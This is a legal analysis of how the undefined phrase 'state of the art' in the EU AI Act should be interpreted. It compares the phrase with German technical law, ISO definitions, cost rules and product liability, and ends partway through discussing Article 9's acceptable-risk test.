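# What "state of the art" means in the obligations of the EU AI Act

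## Where does the AI Act use "state of the art", and who is bound by it?

The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have begun to apply in stages since February 2025. It covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Much of it resembles product-safety law, with documentation, testing, marking and inspections. In several places, though, it requires testing or protection to reflect, or take into account, the "state of the art" instead of specifying how good it has to be. This wording lets the law keep pace with technology without constant amendment, but somebody later has to decide what the state of the art was on a given day, and the Act does not define the term.

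### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. A system is something people use for a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A model is a trained component that developers can build into many systems.

Among AI systems, the heavy duties apply to those classed as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that existing EU safety law covers and requires an outside body to check. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on loans and identifying people remotely by their biometric data. All high-risk systems must meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which run from risk management and data quality to human oversight,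 accuracy and cybersecurity.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into their own products. Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly those at the frontier, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard changes as models improve, though the test does not use the phrase "state of the art". Article 51(2)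 presumes that a model passes the test once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), but the provider can try to rebut the presumption.

Most of these duties fall on the provider. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or for free, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that only uses a system in its work is a deployer. Fine-tuning somebody else's model does not automatically make a company the provider of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that builds its model into its own system and releases that system has also put the model on the market,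 as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it has met the requirements the standard covers. A code of practice is a set of commitments that providers sign voluntarily, and the relevant one here is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, model providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but only the standard gives them the presumption. A provider that uses neither has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose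 models, is part of the Commission, and under Article 3 every reference to the Office means the Commission.

### The passages

The European Parliament and the Council, the Union's lawmakers, amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Eight articles of the consolidated text now contain the phrase:

| Provision | Wording | Whom it binds | What the phrase qualifies | Applies from |
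|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4a(1)(b), formerly 10(5)(b) | "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures" | Anyone who processes sensitive personal data to detect or correct bias in AI | A condition on a permission | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 8(1) | "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies" | Providers of high-risk systems | A duty: meeting the high-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
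| Article 25(4) | "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | A duty: the help that their contract must specify | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50(2) | "generally acknowledged state of the art, as may be reflected in relevant technical standards" | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | A duty: marking the output as artificial | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
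| Article 51(3) | "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" | The Commission | A threshold: which models count as posing systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 53(1)(c) | "including through state-of-the-art technologies" | Providers of all general-purpose models, open-source ones included | A duty: finding and respecting copyright opt-outs | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55(1)(a) | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Providers of models with systemic risk | A duty: model evaluation | 2 August 2025 |
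| Article 96(1) | "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI" | The Commission | Its guidelines on applying the Act | 2 August 2026 |

Read literally, Article 8(1) addresses the machine ("High-risk AI systems shall comply"). Article 16 puts the duty on the provider.

The phrase also appears in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles. Recitals impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

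| Recital | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI" | Measures to meet the high-risk requirements |
| 65 | "the state of the art in AI" | Choice of risk-management measures for high-risk systems |
| 74 | "the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems |
| 88 | "the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Help from suppliers |
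| 111 | "the state of the art at the time of entry into force" | Training computation as a sign of capability |
| 116 | "reflect the state of the art" | Codes of practice |
| 121 | "in line with the state of the art" | Harmonised standards |
| 133 | "the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Marking generated content |

In most of these places the phrase sets the level at which a company must perform. Article 51(3) instead binds the Commission, which must adjust the thresholds for systemic risk when, for instance, more efficient algorithms have made the old number misleading. In recital 111 the phrase refers to what experts knew in August 2024, namely that training computation was one workable approximation of a model's capabilities, so its meaning there is fixed to that date. In recital 121 it describes the technical solutions that standards should supply. A provider with a good standard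 would then have the standard-setters' judgement of what the state of the art is.

Roughly speaking, the Act's rules for AI systems include the qualifier "generally acknowledged" before "state of the art", and its rules for models omit it. The difference may come from the drafting history, since the Commission proposed the rules for high-risk systems in April 2021 and negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models later. Recital 65 also omits the qualifier, although it deals with the same systems as recital 64, which includes it. This looks more like loose drafting than design. If the difference is deliberate, its purpose could be to make providers of frontier models use the best tools available, while makers of CV-sorting software need only keep up with what the field accepts. But the omission may matter less than it seems, because the text of *Article 55* on activeMind.legal calls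 for *standardised* protocols and tools, and standardised protocols are rarely new.

Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define "state of the art". The term was not among the 68 definitions adopted with the Act, and lawmakers did not add it in 2026, when they added definitions of small and mid-sized companies and rewrote the one for "safety component". The Commission's own statements outside the Act are hard to reconcile. According to a plain-language summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 8* page, high-risk systems must take into account "the latest developments in AI technology". The Commission's standardisation request, its formal order to the standards bodies, does define the term, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the definition. It is based on consolidated findings and accepted good practice, and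 does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage", as the latest developments in AI often are. Neither text settles what the Act means, because the Commission marks the summary as not legally binding and the request is a mandate to standards bodies.

### What applies now and what the amendment moved

The duties on general-purpose models in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out from the consolidated text. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 101, which gives the power to fine model providers, has applied only since 2 August 2026, so a breach of Article 55 carried no risk of a fine before then. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

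The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for products. The amending regulation, whose full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the reason was that the standards meant to supply providers with technical solutions were late. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

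At present, no provider has to meet the generally acknowledged state of the art under Article 8(1). The state-of-the-art duties that already apply cover marking generated content, copyright technology and model evaluation, along with the data-protection condition for anyone who relies on Article 4a. Any dispute over the phrase in the near future will probably concern a chatbot or its underlying model rather than a CV sorter.

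The amendment made mostly minor changes to some of the passages that use the phrase. Lawmakers deleted Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data (on health or ethnicity, for example) to find and correct bias, and moved its conditions almost word for word into the new Article 4a. The permission now extends to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, so the requirement of "state-of-the-art security" applies to many more people. In Article 25(4), lawmakers added AI models to the list of things a supplier may supply, kept the generally acknowledged state of the art as the basis for the supplier's help, and made breaches subject to fines. In Articles 50 and 96, they changed only sentences that don't use the phrase. Articles 8, 51, 53 and 55 and the 2024 recitals are unchanged.

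AI in machinery is no longer among the products that Articles 8 to 15 cover directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The AI Office now has sole oversight of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It will therefore interpret both "generally acknowledged state of the art" and "state of the art" for a company that sells an assistant based on its own model. National authorities will oversee most other high-risk systems.

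In 2026, the same lawmakers used a standard other than "state of the art" in their new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. The ban exempts certain systems if the provider has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" in place. It is unclear whether this standard is stricter or laxer than the state of the art.

### Where alignment comes in

Alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour accord with human intent and values, has a small place in the Act. Recital 110, which describes the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that "international approaches" have identified. The others include help with chemical or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The lawmakers report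 the concern about alignment there but do not tell anyone to act on it.

Annex XI, which lists what technical documentation must contain, also mentions alignment. Providers of models with systemic risk must describe, where applicable, "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This requires them only to document these adaptations, so a provider that did no alignment work would have nothing to describe and would not have to start.

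No article requires a provider to align an AI model or system. Among Articles 8 to 15, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces in full, Articles 14 and 15 come closest. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system's output or stop the system, and Article 15 requires that the system perform consistently. Both can overlap with alignment in practice, but they concern a product's reliability and people's control over it, regardless of what its model has learned to pursue.

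For general-purpose models, Article 55(1)(b) covers misalignment indirectly. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources". If a model's misalignment is such a source, its provider must address it. The phrase "state of the art" does not appear in point (b) but in point (a), on evaluation, which requires adversarial testing aimed at identifying and mitigating those same risks. The state-of-the-art standard therefore applies more clearly to how a provider looks for misalignment than to what it must do after finding it.

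## What did the phrase already mean in European law before the AI Act?

European lawmakers had used "state of the art" in technical laws for decades before the AI Act, usually without defining it. *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik* (Heselhaus, 2023), a legal opinion for the Swiss environment agency, identifies seven variants in EU environmental and technical law, including "state of the art", "generally acknowledged state of the art" and "state of science and technology". The only variant with a definition is "best available techniques", which comes from the law on industrial emissions. A court interpreting the AI Act would start from these earlier uses, some of which conflict with each other.

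### The German ladder

German lawyers have worked out the distinctions most fully. The legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer proposed three grades of technical requirement in 1976, and Germany's highest court adopted them in 1978 in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A farmer who lived within a mile of the reactor had sued to have its licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court suspected that parliament had left too much open and referred the question to the highest court.

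Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges held that a parliament regulating a changing technology may use undefined terms, and that the authorities and courts must then make up the "regulatory deficit". They reasoned that rigid rules would hold back technical progress and so make people less safe. They then compared three formulas that parliament could have chosen.

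The least demanding is the *generally accepted rules of technology*. To apply it, an authority only needs to find out what most practitioners think. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, adds a condition from a 1996 ruling that the solution must also have proved itself in practice. Lawyers presume that a published German standard reflects the accepted rules until somebody shows otherwise. The drawback, according to the Federal Constitutional Court, is that these rules always lag behind the technology.

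The middle step is the *Stand der Technik*, the German for "state of the art" (the German term here always means this step). It requires neither general recognition nor practical confirmation, so it can include a method that most of the industry has yet to adopt. This makes it harder for authorities and courts to establish the facts, since they can no longer simply ask what most engineers do. Janal's lecture slides, *Produktsicherheitsrecht*, describe this step as the front line of technical development.

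German statutes are a little more cautious than the judges were. *SMART* (Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz, 2022), a paper on assessing the maturity of security technologies, quotes the definition in the federal emissions law. The definition covers "advanced processes, facilities or modes of operation" whose development indicates that a technique is suitable in practice, and it gives special weight to comparable processes that have already worked in operation. So a technique needn't be common, but there has to be some reason to think it would work outside the laboratory. The University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, a guidance text on workplace safety, treats the *Stand der Technik* as a relative level of protection, which an employer finds by comparing solutions that companies already use. On that reading, a technique that no company uses would be unlikely to qualify.

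The top step is the *state of science and technology*, which the Atomic Energy Act used. It refers to the latest scientific knowledge, but commentators disagree about whether it is limited to what is feasible. KAN summarises it as what is technically feasible at present. Kumari and colleagues say that it applies whether or not the protection is feasible and available, and Janal notes that it may cover what engineers cannot yet build. The second reading fits the ladder better, because a standard limited to feasible technology would be hard to tell apart from the *Stand der Technik*. On that reading, if scientists consider a precaution necessary and nobody can build it, the plant gets no licence.

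Even the top step does not require zero risk. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the probability of an accident must be lower the graver the harm, but that authorities may license a plant even if they cannot rule out damage with absolute certainty. Zech (2021), in *Einführung in das Technikrecht*, a German textbook on technology law, quotes a further passage in which the judges call the uncertainty beyond the threshold of "practical reason" inescapable and something all citizens have to bear. He also reports a 2010 case about a complaint that the particle accelerator at CERN might create a black hole and end the world. For damage on that scale, the judges required that it be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology, and they found that it was.

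Some scholars doubt that the ladder has three steps. Heselhaus reports that Battis and Gusy see too little difference between the accepted rules and the *Stand der Technik*, because the accepted rules should also stay up to date. Nicklisch denies any essential difference between the three steps, arguing that nobody can refuse general recognition to a correct scientific finding. Heselhaus replies that this underrates the differences in what is technically and operationally feasible at each step. That seems right, because practitioners often take years to accept a correct finding, and legal disputes are likely to concern that period.

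### The definition used by standards bodies

Engineers who write standards use their own definition, from ISO/IEC Guide 2, an international vocabulary of standardisation that the European standards bodies adopted as EN 45020. It defines the state of the art as the developed stage of technical capability in products, processes and services at a given time, based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. Because the findings must be consolidated, a striking result from one team is not enough until other people's work has consolidated it.

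The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, repeats this definition. It adds a note that the state of the art is what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology and medicine, which is not necessarily the most advanced solution. According to the note, this is sometimes called the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the phrase used in Article 8(1) of the AI Act. The Commission's standardisation request for the Act defines the term in much the same way.

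This definition belongs near the generally accepted rules on the German ladder, despite its name. Heselhaus reaches a similar result from the wording of EU directives. The directive on electromagnetic compatibility, for instance, assumes that harmonised standards reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". He takes "acknowledged" as a sign that a technique must already be widespread, which makes the legal requirement rise more slowly.

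Heselhaus also gives a reason not to read too much into the qualifier "generally acknowledged". The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 uses "state of the art", "generally acknowledged state of the art" and "current state of the art" in different places, and he doubts that these have to be different standards. His only exception is "state of science and technology", which the regulation uses for clinical investigations. This variation within one regulation makes it more likely that loose drafting also explains why Article 55 of the AI Act omits "generally acknowledged".

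A written standard is good evidence of the state of the art, but it can go out of date. In its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, the Commission assumes that harmonised standards reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art. KAN notes that a standard that no longer does so would have to lose its presumption of conformity. Germany's Federal Supreme Court similarly held in 1998 that national standards may reflect accepted practice or lag behind it. Zech compares a standard's role in court to that of an expert opinion prepared in advance.

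### Cost

The older laws differ most visibly in whether they let a company take cost into account. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on the security of personal data, requires appropriate measures "taking into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation" and several other factors, and the company has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The first directive on network and information security, from 2016, mentioned only the state of the art in the corresponding articles. Kumari and colleagues found its economic limit in a recital, which warns against a disproportionate financial burden on operators. The directive's 2022 successor, NIS2, puts the cost of implementation in the article itself.

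Other texts make cost part of the definition. Under section 161 of the Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, as KAN sets it out, a technical solution corresponds to the state of the art if it uses the most effective technical means available at a reasonable cost, given the total cost of that category of machinery and the seriousness of the harm. The solution must also be generally available on the market, and manufacturers are not expected to adopt anything "still at the development stage". The Industrial Emissions Directive defines "best available techniques" similarly. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment, but a technique is "available" only if it has been developed to a scale at which the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions.

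If the definition includes cost, an unaffordable technique is never the state of the art, so the authority has to show that the technique was affordable. If cost is a separate factor, an unaffordable technique can be the state of the art, but the company still has an excuse for not using it. Heselhaus records that the two approaches have long competed. German environmental lawyers traditionally identify the best technique first and then consider its economic effects. In 1983, the Commission instead proposed a definition that excluded measures with unreasonable costs, but the lawmakers did not adopt it.

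EU medical-device law is an example of rules that excluded cost altogether. The directives in force in 2010 required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The ISO 14971 standard treated this as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a manufacturer weigh the expense of a further reduction. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the Commission objected that year. The European edition of the standard then stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

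The rule that manufacturers reduce risk "as far as possible" worked poorly. The bodies that certify medical devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and at least one consultancy advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced a risk as far as possible. A phrase meant to describe the available technology therefore came to mark the point at which a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. The Medical Devices Regulation later softened the rule by defining "as far as possible" to mean as far as a risk can be reduced without harming the balance of benefit and risk.

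The AI Act mentions cost alongside the state of the art in some provisions but not in others. Article 50(2), on marking generated content, lists the costs of implementation next to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 8(1), on high-risk systems, and Article 55(1)(a), on evaluating the most advanced models, do not mention cost. A lawyer for an authority could argue that the lawmakers left it out deliberately. Heselhaus argues, in the context of pressure equipment, that a technique gains general recognition only once many companies consider it economically reasonable. A provider of a high-risk system could therefore reasonably reply that the word "acknowledged" includes cost indirectly. Article 55 does not use that word, so a provider there would have to rely on the word "standardised" or on the general principle that EU obligations must be proportionate.

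### Knowledge that counts against a producer

Product liability law sets a much higher standard, although for a different purpose. Under Directive 85/374, a producer must compensate people whom a defective product injures, even if nobody was careless. Under the *development-risk defence* in Article 7(e), the producer escapes liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states could opt out of this defence, but Zech counts only two that did, Finland and Luxembourg. A new directive, which expressly covers software, replaces Directive 85/374 for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and keeps the defence.

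The leading case is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1997. The British statute allowed the defence where a producer "of products of the same description" could not be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission complained that this turned an objective test of what was known into a test of what a reasonable manufacturer would have known. The Court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute in that way. It also explained that the directive's test is the objective state of knowledge, including its most advanced level, rather than the industry's customary safety practices or what the particular producer knew.

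The Court's one added limit was that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. He thought it unrealistic to expect a European producer to know of that work, whereas an American study in an international English-language journal would count against the producer at once. An accessible finding counts even if nobody has adopted it or the industry disagrees with it.

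### One technique under every yardstick

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method for catching a dangerous kind of error in an automated system and reports that it works in tests on the laboratory's own system. Six months later, no competitor uses the method, and a manufacturer sells a product without it. Whether that product meets the state of the art depends almost entirely on which of the phrase's meanings from earlier European law applies.

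| Yardstick | Does the method count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | No | Most practitioners have neither tried nor accepted it |
| *Stand der Technik* | Possibly | It needs no general recognition, but one test is thin evidence that it is suitable in practice |
| State of science and technology | Yes, as knowledge to weigh | The latest findings count before anyone uses them |
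| ISO/IEC Guide 2 and ISO 14971 | No | One laboratory's result is not a consolidated finding |
| Guide to the Machinery Directive | No | The market does not generally offer it |
| Best available techniques | Probably not | Nobody has developed it to industrial scale |
| GDPR Article 32 and NIS2 | Unclear | Neither law defines the state of the art, and cost and risk also count |
| Development-risk defence | Yes, if accessible | The most advanced knowledge counts, whatever the industry does |

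The *Stand der Technik* is difficult to apply. Under the formula in the Kalkar decision, it does not matter that no competitors use the method. The definition in the emissions law requires more of an authority, which must show that the test indicates practical suitability. An expert witness might say that a test on one system tells us little about a different product, and a court could reasonably agree. The *Stand der Technik* can therefore be a demanding standard in principle and still lead to few findings of breach, because there is usually little evidence for a new method at the relevant time.

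In the last row of the table, the laboratory has published a remedy, but the defence concerns the discovery of a defect. If the paper also revealed the error for the first time, in a journal that the manufacturer could have read, the manufacturer can no longer claim that the defect was undiscoverable. If everybody already knew about the error and only the remedy is new, the defence was never available. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, which depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy a safety authority and still have to pay compensation for the same product.

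The method would meet these standards at different times. If two more laboratories confirm the result and a rival adopts the method, it probably becomes *Stand der Technik* before most of the industry uses it. Under the guide to the Machinery Directive, manufacturers are expected to use it once suppliers generally offer it at a reasonable price, whether or not their competitors do. It enters the generally accepted rules, and probably meets the ISO definition, later still, when practitioners have enough experience with it to regard it as good practice.

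The laws also set different times for the comparison. For the development-risk defence, the relevant time is when the product goes into circulation. Article 25 of the GDPR, on building data protection into a system's design, applies both when a company chooses its methods and while it processes the data, so the company cannot rely on having been up to date at launch. Kumari and colleagues point out that a certificate is therefore weak proof of compliance, since the certifier does not have to keep checking whether the company has kept up.

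### What a European court could take from this

The comparison supports a less demanding reading of an undefined phrase in product-safety law. Laws closely related to the AI Act's high-risk rules, such as those on medical devices and electromagnetic compatibility, use the same "generally acknowledged" wording, and their supporting standards equate it with accepted good practice. A provider of a high-risk system would therefore have a strong argument that Article 8(1) does not oblige it to adopt the six-month-old method. The argument is weaker for models under Article 55, which omits "generally acknowledged". Its wording resembles the *Stand der Technik*, but it also resembles the phrase in Guide 2, which omits those words too and still requires consolidated findings.

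None of these meanings binds the Court of Justice. Under its settled case law, set out in *Ekro* (Case 327/82), a 1984 judgment about export refunds for beef, a term in EU law normally has an independent and uniform meaning throughout the Union, unless the provision refers to national law. Without this rule, the same AI system could be lawful in Austria and unlawful in Germany. The Court works out the meaning from the provision's context and the legislation's purpose. The AI Act does not refer to national law for the meaning of "state of the art", so a German judge cannot simply apply the Kalkar ladder to it.

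The German text of Article 8(1) does not fit the ladder. Its phrase, *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, combines "generally acknowledged" from the lowest step with "state of the art" from the middle one. The Court of Justice has not been strict about these terms either. Heselhaus found that the German version of a 1980 judgment on electrical equipment used "rules of technology" where the directive had "state of safety technology". A German lawyer would see two different legal standards, but the Court treated them as one.

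The purpose of the legislation could still lead a court to read the phrase more strictly. Article 1 of the AI Act aims at a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, and a court might hesitate to let an industry keep its own duty low by not adopting anything new. EU environmental law guards against this by having regulators, companies and other interested parties work out the best available techniques for each industry. The Commission then publishes conclusions that set a minimum for permits. Heselhaus puts the interval between updates at ten to eleven years, which would be far too slow for AI. For high-risk systems, the AI Act leaves much of the work of defining the state of the art to harmonised standards. If a standard is missing or out of date and a national court is in doubt about the phrase, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of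 last instance generally must.

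## What must a high-risk AI system do to meet the generally acknowledged state of the art?

No older definition binds the Court of Justice, so the meaning of Article 8(1) depends first on its own words. It requires high-risk AI systems to comply with Articles 9 to 15, "taking into account" their intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". Article 8(1) also requires providers to take into account the risk management system required by Article 9 when they ensure compliance.

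### The words of Article 8(1)

"Shall comply" makes the requirements mandatory for the provider, but the state of the art is not itself one of them. An authority would probably have to allege a breach of a particular requirement, such as Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, and use the state of the art to show how much that article required. The state of the art matters more for some requirements than for others. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must, with some exceptions, confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, and better technology does not change that number. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is hard to specify without knowing what similar systems achieve.

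"Taking into account" is weaker than "comply with", or than "reflecting" in Article 55. The provider has to consider the state of the art and should be able to justify departing from it, for instance because an accepted method doesn't work on its kind of data. The wording also leaves open whether the state of the art raises or limits what a requirement demands, so an authority could rely on it to demand more from a vague requirement, and a provider could rely on it to explain why it did no more.

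The provider largely determines a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Caballero Cuevas (2025), in *The principles for interpreting the requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a commentary for a Swiss banking-law centre, argues that misuse is not part of the intended purpose, because the provider has only limited control over what third parties do. That seems right for the first sentence of Article 8(1), but the second sentence makes misuse relevant. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the results affect how it has to meet the other requirements. If recruiters are likely to let a ranking tool decide on its own, the provider can't ignore this just because the manual tells them not to.

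The words "on AI and AI-related technologies" suggest that "generally acknowledged" means acknowledged by the AI field as a whole. A maker of recruitment software could therefore not easily defend a weak bias test by showing that its competitors use nothing better, if engineers who build credit-scoring systems have long treated a stronger test as routine and it works just as well on CVs. Caballero Cuevas understands the phrase as the body of well-established and recognised *best* practices in AI, but the Commission's definition, on which he relies, refers to *good* practice. The Commission's word is more lenient because several methods can be good practice at the same time, which would leave the provider a choice among them.

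### How the phrase moved from Article 9 to Article 8

Article 9(3) of the Commission's 2021 proposal, on risk management, required providers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art when choosing measures against risks, including as reflected in harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can issue if suitable standards are missing). Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that France proposed deleting this sentence while it chaired the Council, and that the Czech Republic, the next chair, kept the deletion. Schuett thought this would change little, because harmonised standards would still give a presumption of conformity. By 2024 the phrase was in Article 8(1), without the reference to standards, so the negotiators seem to have kept the phrase but moved it.

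In the 2021 proposal, "generally acknowledged state of the art" applied only to risk management measures. It now applies to every requirement in Articles 9 to 15, including those on data, record-keeping and human oversight. A provider that tests for bias with an unrepresentative set of CVs might have met the proposal's state-of-the-art requirement by choosing good risk controls. Under the final text, an authority can also judge the test data against the state of the art.

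Dropping the reference to standards matters less. Article 50(2), on marking generated content, still describes the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards", so an authority could argue that the omission from Article 8(1) was deliberate and that a standard does not define the whole state of the art there. But since the presumption of conformity survives, this argument would help only against a provider whose standard was incomplete or out of date.

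Moving the phrase "state of the art" also affected the test of acceptable risk. In the 2021 proposal, Article 9(3) on the state of the art and Article 9(4) on acceptable risk imposed separate conditions on the same measures. The state of the art now qualifies compliance with all of Article 9, including the test of acceptable risk. A provider can therefore argue that a risk is acceptable if it remains after the provider has used every acknowledged method. That argument would have been harder to make under the proposal, though nothing suggests that the negotiators moved the phrase to make it easier.

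### Whether the Commission's definition governs the Act

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", whether in a product, a process or a service. This capability must rest on "consolidated findings" from science, technology and practical experience, and must be "accepted as good practice in technology". The wording quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that the term "does not necessarily imply" the newest research if that research is still experimental or the technology is immature.

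The condition about good practice was added later. The Commission's draft of December 2022, as quoted by Fraser and Bello y Villarino, referred to consolidated findings and experimental research but not to good practice. A well-proven method could have counted as state of the art under that draft even if hardly anyone used it, but the current wording also requires acceptance in the field. This brings the definition close to the ISO 14971 note on medical devices.

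Formally, the definition governs only the standards. The decision, which expires on 28 February 2027, is addressed to the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec, and the definition appears in an annex of requirements for the standards they write. An implementing decision of the Commission cannot change the meaning of a law that the Parliament and the Council adopted. Most of the definition was available from December 2022, but the lawmakers did not copy it into Article 3 of the Act.

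A court would still probably treat the definition as good evidence of what engineers mean by the term, without being bound by it. In the recitals of its request, the European Commission cites Article 8 and then asks for standards that "reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art". If Article 8(1) required much more than the definition does, a provider could follow a standard that the Commission had approved and still break the law. That is possible, because the presumption of conformity is rebuttable, but it would defeat much of the purpose of having standards. Commentators already apply the definition to the Act itself. Caballero Cuevas and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* both do so without discussing whether it applies there.

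Even if the definition governed the Act, it would not settle every case. "Does not necessarily imply" means that the state of the art need not include experimental research but may. Caballero Cuevas states a firmer rule, that it should not include such research. This rule fits the rest of the definition better, because an experimental result is seldom a consolidated finding and hardly ever accepted practice.

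*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* treats knowledge of every risk source it lists as part of the state of the art. It labels some of the countermeasures "experimental", because the literature often shows that they have an effect but contains little mature knowledge of their drawbacks. On that view, a provider may have to recognise a risk for which the state of the art contains no mature remedy. Article 8(1) does not say what the provider must then do, which makes Article 9(5) important.

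### The separate test of acceptable risk

Under Article 9(5), which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces, the risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must then add mitigations and controls for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

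The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Parliament's amendments changed this to "as far as technically feasible", which is in the final text. The Parliament also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text omits "reasonably" from that phrase.

A method can be technically feasible without being generally acknowledged, for example if it works in a provider's own system but the rest of the field has never heard of it. Article 9(5) alone would require the provider to use that method. The question is whether Article 8(1) limits "technically feasible" to what is feasible with generally acknowledged methods.

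The Act also does not define when a risk is acceptable. Schuett borrows a definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to including safety in standards, under which the acceptable level of risk depends on the context and "the current values of society". He interprets this definition in light of the Act's aim of a high level of protection. He concedes that researchers have not worked out how to set thresholds, such as how fair a system must be, and that providers will have to use their own definitions or popular ones until standards provide guidance.

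### A ceiling or a floor

Suppose a provider has taken every generally acknowledged measure and a serious risk remains. On what I call the *ceiling* reading, the provider has done all the law can require, and the remaining risk counts as acceptable. On the *floor* reading, the provider has met only the minimum, and somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the system may not go on sale.

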